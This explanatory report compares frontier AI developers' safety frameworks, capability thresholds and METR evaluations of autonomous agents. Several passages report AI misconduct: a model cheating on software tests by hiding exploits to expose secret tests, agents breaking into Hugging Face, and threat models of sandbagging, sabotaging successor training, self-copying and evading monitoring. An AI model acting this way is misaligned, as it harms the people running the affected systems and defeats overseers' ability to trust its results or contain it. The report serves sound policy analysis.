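# How frontier AI developers respond to the risks of autonomous models: safety frameworks, staged release and the pace of research

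## Autonomous models and the safety frameworks written for them

A safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about its own frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. It lists the abilities that could make a model dangerous and commits the developer to certain protections once a model has them. Three of the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each have one. When they wrote their first versions, in 2023 and 2024, people mostly used such models by typing a question and reading the answer. By late 2026, OpenAI's researchers were handing models half a day's work at a time and looking at the result afterwards. Much of the dispute about the frameworks is about that change.

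### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own before a person checks the result. The model only produces text. Software called a scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a file, and returns the results to the model. The model then picks its next action, and this repeats until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may produce. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests this way, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

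A person who reads each answer before acting on it can catch a bad one in time, but an agent acts before anyone has checked its output. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being acceptable and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has only about a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of containing no bad step. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this figure is only illustrative, but it shows how a fault too rare to matter in conversation can matter over a long run. Tools also make each fault more serious, because a wrong command can delete a database or reach a computer that belongs to somebody else.

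By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Daily agent time per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Nobody can follow the work of 16 agents as it happens. Copies of one model also tend to share its flaws, and they can pass work to one another, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

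### Misuse, loss of control, and research that outruns oversight

The frameworks deal with a small set of extreme outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Three dangers could lead to harm on that scale.

Misuse, in which a person uses a model to help them do deliberate harm, is the most familiar risk. Developers worry mainly about biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Autonomy makes misuse worse because an agent does the work as well as giving advice. Someone who could never carry out the steps of an intrusion can give the agent the goal and have it carry them out.

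Loss of control, which needs no malicious user, occurs when a model does things its developer did not intend and evades or resists correction. OpenAI's framework covers several forms of this, including sandbagging (performing worse in a safety test than in real use), undermining the safeguards around the model, and surviving and copying itself without human help. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported milder, related behaviour in its summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. METR was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was so visible. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* includes METR's warning that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have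 learned to evade detection. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication, which is a reason for caution about its reassuring parts.

The third danger is that AI systems speed up AI research until people can no longer keep track of it. A developer needs time to test a model and build protections for it. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon evaluation (described below). OpenAI argues that if new abilities arrive faster than this work can proceed, existing oversight may fail to identify the new risks, including risks to human control of the system. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build better ones.

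Some evidence suggests that the acceleration has begun. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Human researchers still directed the work. Staff with access to the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves little weight. The benchmark estimate is better founded, though outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community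 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

One danger can worsen another. In its framework, OpenAI says that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act for long stretches undirected might get past the sandbox (the sealed computing environment meant to contain it) or the monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. Yet in the same version, OpenAI placed long-range autonomy among its "research categories", where it studies a risk without a full set of thresholds, because it considered the threat models too immature. OpenAI set firm thresholds for misuse and self-improvement, but for long-range autonomy it mainly promised extra documentation once a model crossed a threshold in some other area.

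### How far autonomy has grown

The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

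p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the model's chance of success, β the steepness of the curve and h the horizon. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half. The horizon measures difficulty, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's series as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last value has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 16 hours or more, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. They are unreliable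 because only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder noted, and a test cannot measure a model's limit if the model fails almost none of the tasks.

Near the ceiling, small decisions by the analyst also change the result a lot. METR (2026) explained in a note on its modelling assumptions that a correction in March 2026 cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating, and METR endorsed neither number. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release on five other tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a fixed budget.

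On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published newer METR results, on a suite with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the headline figures from the news site The Information: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the 2025 paper. The figures are second-hand, but they fit the older series. A horizon of twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

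The growth rate of time horizons looks more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

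METR's time horizons may not carry over to real work. Its original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether a model succeeded. The new suite includes some tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do inside companies. Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support his view. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. These figures suggest that agents succeed half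 the time on tasks of two or three hours, far short of a week.

Both measurements can be right because they measure different things, and each is relevant to different dangers. The long horizons are probably the better guide to cyber misuse or an agent escaping its sandbox, since breaking into a computer is a self-contained task with an obvious test of success, much like the software and security tasks in METR's suite. OpenAI's shorter horizons are probably the better guide to the automation of research, where somebody has to decide what is worth trying.

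### If a model can do this, then that safeguard must be in place

All the frameworks grew out of the rule that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place before the developer goes further. To apply it, a developer works out how an ability could lead to disaster, defines the level at which the risk becomes serious (the capability threshold), tests each new model against that threshold, and prepares the safeguards needed if a model reaches it. OpenAI's version has two levels. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards ready before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them ready during development.

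Conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Someone who doubts that models will ever help build a weapon gives up nothing by promising precautions in case they do. The restrictions apply only once a model has the ability that justifies them, which is roughly what Anthropic means when it calls for risk governance to be "proportional".

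Both halves of the if-then rule can fail, however. The "if" depends on a clear test result. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The "then" depends on knowing which safeguards to apply. When OpenAI issued version 2 of its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified safeguards for a Critical model. If a model reached that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

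Anthropic published the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish such frameworks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate protection, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The companies revise their policies often, and by the end of May 2026 Anthropic was on its eighth version and Google DeepMind on its fourth.

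### Where a developer can stop

Developers train a model in stages and can stop at any of them. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a huge body of data by predicting what comes next. Stopping here prevents a dangerous ability from arising at all, but the developer must decide before it can test the finished model. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Much of an agent's skill comes from this stage, and the model may already be using tools, so the developer needs to contain it during training.

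Recent history suggests that monitoring only one stage of training would miss a great deal. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI concedes that it had little text to test on, but if the measurements hold up, nearly all of its progress in that period came from later training. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

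After training a model, the developer uses it for its own work, which is called internal deployment, and then may release it to the public. Halting before release protects against misuse by customers but does much less about the other two dangers, because the model may already be writing code and running experiments inside the company. The models behind the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic were all unreleased. Even a model that nobody uses needs guarding, because a thief who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for stronger security at the High level during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

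## The capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards

A capability threshold is usually a sentence or two long, and its wording determines whether a developer must secure a model's weights, restrict who uses it or stop training it. The latest known versions of the three frameworks are OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025), Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) and Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026). All three cover chemical and biological weapons, where the main worry is the help a model could give a person. The thresholds relevant to autonomy concern hacking, AI research and the evasion of human control.

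OpenAI has two levels for each area it tracks. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model brings a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, though the one for hacking is closer to OpenAI's High level than to its Critical level. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic tied its thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), until it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

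### Hacking

A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of hacking. It could do so by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then guard the model's weights more strictly during development and have safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, before using the model on a large scale inside the company.

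A model reaches the much higher Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A model at this level triggers the halt on development described earlier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model rated Critical, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced.

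Google DeepMind has one cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company recommends "security level 2+" for such a model's weights. The number comes from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. The plus sign means added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind decided against a higher level because defenders can also use AI and because tighter security slows innovation.

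Google DeepMind requires its other cyber safeguards, such as monitoring users and training the model to refuse, only for release outside the company. It considers background checks and access limits enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. This reasoning doesn't cover a model that attacks something during internal work without anyone misusing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Google DeepMind would have to catch that case under its misalignment rules.

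Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for hacking skill alone. Version 2.2 (2025) listed "cyber operations" as an ability to keep assessing, because the company did not yet know where to set a threshold or what reaching it should require. Version 3.4 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems and one for automated research.

### Automating AI research

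OpenAI rates a model High in "AI self-improvement" if it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The only safeguard this level triggers is stricter security for the model's weights. OpenAI treats the level mainly as a warning that self-improvement may be starting to speed up, and it wants its spending on safety research and security to be well advanced by then.

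OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research, and either of two signs triggers a halt. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is that the company makes a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

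Google DeepMind also has two levels, but the lower one depends on what a model has already done. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" when the company has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 for the lower threshold, with measures that stop anyone acting alone from accessing the model's weights. For the higher threshold it recommends level 4, which further isolates the weights, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level.

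Both levels also require a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind must have one before release and before "high-risk" internal use, which explicitly includes automating AI research. It may keep training the model without a safety case as long as it judges the security adequate.

Anthropic has changed its research thresholds more than either of the others. In version 2.2, a model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then needed ASL-3 security, which protects the weights from non-state thieves, and a written case that it had found and reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals. A model reached AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. That level required, at a minimum, security against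 states. Anthropic first tested for an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model fell short, the company could rule out both levels.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer includes a threshold based on the entry-level researcher. It has one threshold for automated research, which a model can cross in either of two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic takes to mean a doubling of its rate, for reasons that probably have to do with automation.

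Progress in AI multiplies, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If effective scale normally grows by a factor g in a year, the doubled rate is

g × g = g²

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year at normal speed, so g is 9, and a year at double speed brings a factor of 81. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. For example, its own staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain, but METR found a far smaller speed-up in benchmark scores.

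METR's estimate of 1.9 is very close to a doubling, but it does not show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Benchmark scores may also not reflect overall capability well. A speed-up of 1.9 is far below the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI treats as a late sign of Critical. Although the two companies use different baselines, OpenAI could accelerate well past Anthropic's threshold and stay below its own.

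Anthropic has also loosened its requirements for models that cross its threshold. Version 2.2 restated a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, though it allowed interim measures if those safeguards could not be put in place immediately. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to check them for problems, test the model's alignment, and have its Risk Reports reviewed externally. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal or misuse the model, and that even the company's own chief executive could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard alone, apart from some promises that depend on what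 its rivals do. Crossing the threshold does not by itself stop training, internal use or release.

### Evading human control

Google DeepMind's framework had a separate, exploratory section on misalignment until April 2026, when version 3.1 merged it with machine-learning research. The lowest level in the merged section is a Tracked Capability Level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if the risk is too great. The two higher levels both concern research, so a model cannot reach a Critical level through skill at deception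 alone.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" depends on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that have at least moderate skill at autonomous work and subterfuge. A developer can therefore move a model across the threshold without retraining it, by giving it wider access. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. It expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. Anthropic commits to describing the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports. It expects to be able to argue that serious sabotage will not happen, but gives no guarantee.

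The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a tracked category called Model Autonomy. In version 2, the company kept only self-improvement as a tracked category and moved the rest of Model Autonomy, including self-copying, to its research categories. Anthropic had made a similar change in October 2024. Its first policy treated the ability to survive and replicate as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the company downgraded this to a checkpoint because it no longer thought the levels it had first considered justified ASL-3. So neither company now has a firm threshold for a model that can copy itself and resist shutdown, although such a model was one of the original worries about autonomy. OpenAI has a section on loss of control in a separate legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. When it announced that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness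 Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The table sets the current thresholds next to one another.

| | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High: runs whole attacks on reasonably defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or devises and executes new attacks. | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. | No threshold. |
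| What follows, and when | High: tighter security during development; misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use. Critical: development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards. | Security level 2+ for the weights; misuse safeguards before release only. | Nothing specified. |
| Faster AI research | High: worth a very good mid-career engineer to every researcher. | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than before. | The rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. |
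| What follows, and when | Tighter security during development. | Security level 3; safety case before release and high-risk internal use. | Security research, logging, alignment tests and outside review; no automatic stop at any stage. |
| Automated AI research | Critical: outdoes human research scientists, or brings a new generation in a fifth of the time. | Does all the work of any Google AI research team at similar cost. | Could replace all research staff at a cost within a factor of five. |
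| What follows, and when | Development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards. | Security level 4, which the whole field would have to adopt; safety case before release and high-risk internal use. | The same measures as for faster research. |
| Evading control | Research categories without thresholds. | Stealthy and aware enough that serious loss of control is possible. | Heavy reliance, wide access and some skill at subterfuge make grave sabotage plausible. |
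| What follows, and when | Possible report on misalignment safeguards once a model is High in a tracked area. | Periodic risk assessment for release and high-risk internal use. | Account of the risk in Risk Reports, at first mainly for internal use. |

### One research agent, several answers

Suppose a developer has an agent that can do research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. A researcher chooses the question and describes the experiment. The agent writes the code, runs it, fixes what breaks and reports the result, and the researcher decides what to try next. The agent works well enough that most of the research staff use it every day.

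At OpenAI this agent would probably be rated High in self-improvement. Its need for a researcher's direction would not count against that rating, since engineers take direction too. Its unreliability might, because an assistant that fails at most of the longer tasks falls short of a very good mid-career engineer. The agent would not be Critical because people still set the agenda, which is where OpenAI itself draws the line. In September 2026 the company stated that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today", as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported. A High rating would require OpenAI to protect the model's weights better. It would require safeguards against misalignment before company-wide use only if the agent was also High in hacking.

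Google DeepMind's classification of the agent would depend on more than its ability. The agent would be below the acceleration level when the company finished it, because nobody would have used it to speed anything up yet. A year later, it might be above that level if its use had substantially sped up AI progress. It would not reach the automation level, because a team that needs a person to choose its questions is not fully automated. It might reach the lower level for stealth and situational awareness, but only if tests showed it had those skills, which an agent can lack even if it is good at experiments.

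Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the agent would have passed the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, and the dispute would have been over whether it had reached AI R&D-4. New researchers also work under direction, but they do more than carry out experiments that someone else has described, so it is debatable whether the agent could "fully automate" their work. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Treating the agent this way would probably have meant ASL-3 security and a written case about misalignment.

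Under version 3.4, the same agent would not meet the threshold for automated research unless the rate of progress had doubled. It could well meet the threshold for misaligned systems, because most of the staff rely on it and its code may go into the next model. Anthropic would then have to account for the risk in its next Risk Report.

The answers differ because the companies measure different things. OpenAI considers how useful the agent is to a researcher, Google DeepMind's lower research level depends on how the pace of progress has changed, and Anthropic now considers both that pace and how far it trusts the agent. None of the three would have to stop training the agent, provided its weights were secure. Anthropic's abandoned rule is the only one under which the agent's research skill alone, before any acceleration in research, would have been a reason to argue that the agent was not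 working against its developer.

### Vague wording and high bars

Critics complain that terms such as "reasonably hardened" and "substantially accelerating" have no agreed meaning. OpenAI does put numbers on severe harm, but Google DeepMind does not. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written the day version 2 appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use. But he objected that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI had promised "stronger requirements" on this point in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

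Stein-Perlman was also moderately worried about where OpenAI had set the thresholds, above all for cyber. The cyber threshold matters more because cyber is the only category in which the High level expressly requires safeguards against misalignment. For any High model, OpenAI lists a report on such safeguards as a potential response, but this is weaker than requiring the safeguards themselves. If the cyber threshold is too high, or the tests underrate a model's hacking ability, a capable research agent can be used throughout the company with no firm requirement for misalignment safeguards. This seems the most serious gap in OpenAI's thresholds, because a research agent is the kind of model that works for long stretches inside the company.

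Some thresholds are also defined in ways that make them trigger late. If OpenAI's "several months" of fivefold speed means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the late sign was met. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only after AI has accelerated progress. To partly offset this delay, OpenAI can act on its early sign, and Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical levels so that it can prepare.

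Anthropic has not replaced its former AI R&D-4 threshold. It concedes in version 3.4 that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible, but it has not added any.

The companies defend loose wording by arguing that precise wording becomes outdated. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because fixed tests can miss new risks or raise false alarms, and because its most accurate tests change often. It later dropped fixed lists of future safeguards as "overly rigid". Google DeepMind argues that the science of risk assessment is still developing and that some of its judgments will be subjective. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

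Anthropic's attempts to define a threshold for automated research support the case for flexibility. It split the threshold in two in March 2025 (version 2.1), replaced it in February 2026 (version 3.0), and reworded it in April (3.1) and again in July (3.4). The July change addressed cases where AI offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to 40 percent of its old pace, but AI tools brought it back to 100 percent. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not count towards the threshold, since the existing trend may continue. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

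That decision makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but less sense if the danger is that people lose track of the work. In the example, AI accounts for 60 percent of all progress, and people may understand much less of the research than they used to, even though the pace has not changed. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers part of this problem, because it depends on how much the company relies on its models.

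Other revisions made smaller changes on autonomy. Anthropic's version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect against. Its versions 3.2 and 3.3, in the spring of 2026, dealt mainly with outside review and biological weapons. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 in February 2025 and 3.0 that September, before the merger in 3.1.

Revision also lets a company loosen a rule as a model approaches it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said before April 2025 that it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Version 2 of its framework allows the release of High models with adequate safeguards. OpenAI's explanation is that a developer can usually reduce a risk without reducing the capability behind it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, assessed Anthropic's rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The institute thought it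 better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the exact wording of a threshold. Even a vague threshold can protect people if the developer must act whenever it cannot show that a model falls below it. OpenAI did this with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical abilities, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them. OpenAI's framework does not spell out such a rule, so outsiders cannot count on the company to do the same next time.

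### The rewrite that OpenAI has announced

Eleven days later, on 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company said that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The findings about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face prompted the decision.

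OpenAI is not known to have published a new version of the framework by late November. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September, with version 2 still in place, and set out the model's safeguards in the announcement. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described guidelines for documenting safety before further reinforcement learning and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

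The rules OpenAI has described in the meantime rely less on thresholds defined in words. The company now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is easier to compare a model with an existing one than with a phrase like "reasonably hardened", but someone still has to judge whether a half-trained model is as capable as Sol, and OpenAI has misjudged a model's capability before. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do, according to an account by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that Constantin relays.

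A safeguard that switches on at a capability threshold may fail to do so if the developer misjudges the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a way to reduce this risk by tying safeguards to a model's stage of development. Frontier models train without live internet access, staff use them with tools only under monitoring, and each model must pass a safety review before internal use and again before release. These rules also burden models that would have been harmless, but they still apply when the developer has misjudged a model. OpenAI has so far published them as a description of its current practice, which it can change without issuing a new version of its framework.

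## How a developer judges whether a level has been reached

No single test can show that a model could replace a company's research staff. Developers therefore test easier work and reason from the result, as Anthropic did with its two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. If the model fails, the developer can rule the level out, but a model that passes may or may not be able to do the larger work. After a pass, the developer mainly knows that it can no longer use the easier test to rule the level out.

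Google DeepMind calls its easier tests "early warning evaluations" and runs them before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It tries to equip the model with the tools and computing power that people are likely to give it, because a badly equipped model looks weaker than it is. The alert thresholds must be far enough below a Critical level that models don't reach that level unnoticed between assessments. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

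For AI research, Google DeepMind may also use the pace of its own work as evidence. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so the speed-up it gets from its models is a fair guide to what they can do. With other dangerous abilities, outsiders might work much harder than the company's testers to draw them out of a model. Anthropic now also relies heavily on how much its models speed up its own research, because its tests became too easy.

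### When the tests become too easy

One benchmark gives a model the materials behind a published paper and asks it to rerun everything and confirm the results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, they had saturated the benchmark, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress.

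The same happened with Anthropic's internal tests. A forum thread that wunan relayed in *wunan's shortform* complained that in one system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) Anthropic had described all its AI research tests as close to saturation. Heavy users of that model estimated their own median speed-up at two times. The original poster suspected these numbers were inflated, but saw very little in the card that ruled out a dramatic acceleration. By July 2026 the criticism had grown stronger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

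In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the evidence Anthropic used, which included internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model. Most of this evidence was not public. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey results gave little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it.

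METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that became available after the model's release. METR's own tests supported this conclusion, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

### The judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it had to decide whether the model crossed the threshold for automated research. This meant judging whether its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, and whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

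Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that its research skills are at or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1 and that it is still far from being able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic made a similar argument in July, when it cleared Claude Opus 5 partly because its research skills were comparable to those of Mythos 5. Such comparisons save a developer from repeating a long assessment for a model that is barely stronger than the last one. But any mistake in the first judgement carries over to later ones, and small gains from one model to the next can add up to a large increase in capability.

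To measure pace, Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Opus 5, for example, scored 162.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161. The acceleration is a ratio of two slopes:

acceleration = (points gained per year now) / (points gained per year in the baseline period)

Anthropic found in September that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". A burst lasting a few months would not count as sustained, and a doubling that came from more chips or staff would not count as attributable to AI.

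Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR had access to the model for ten business days. Its five tasks included the model-training contest and a conceptual reasoning task in which the model worked with a set of rated arguments. METR looked at whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The testing is useful evidence about the model, but it does not independently confirm that Anthropic was below the threshold.

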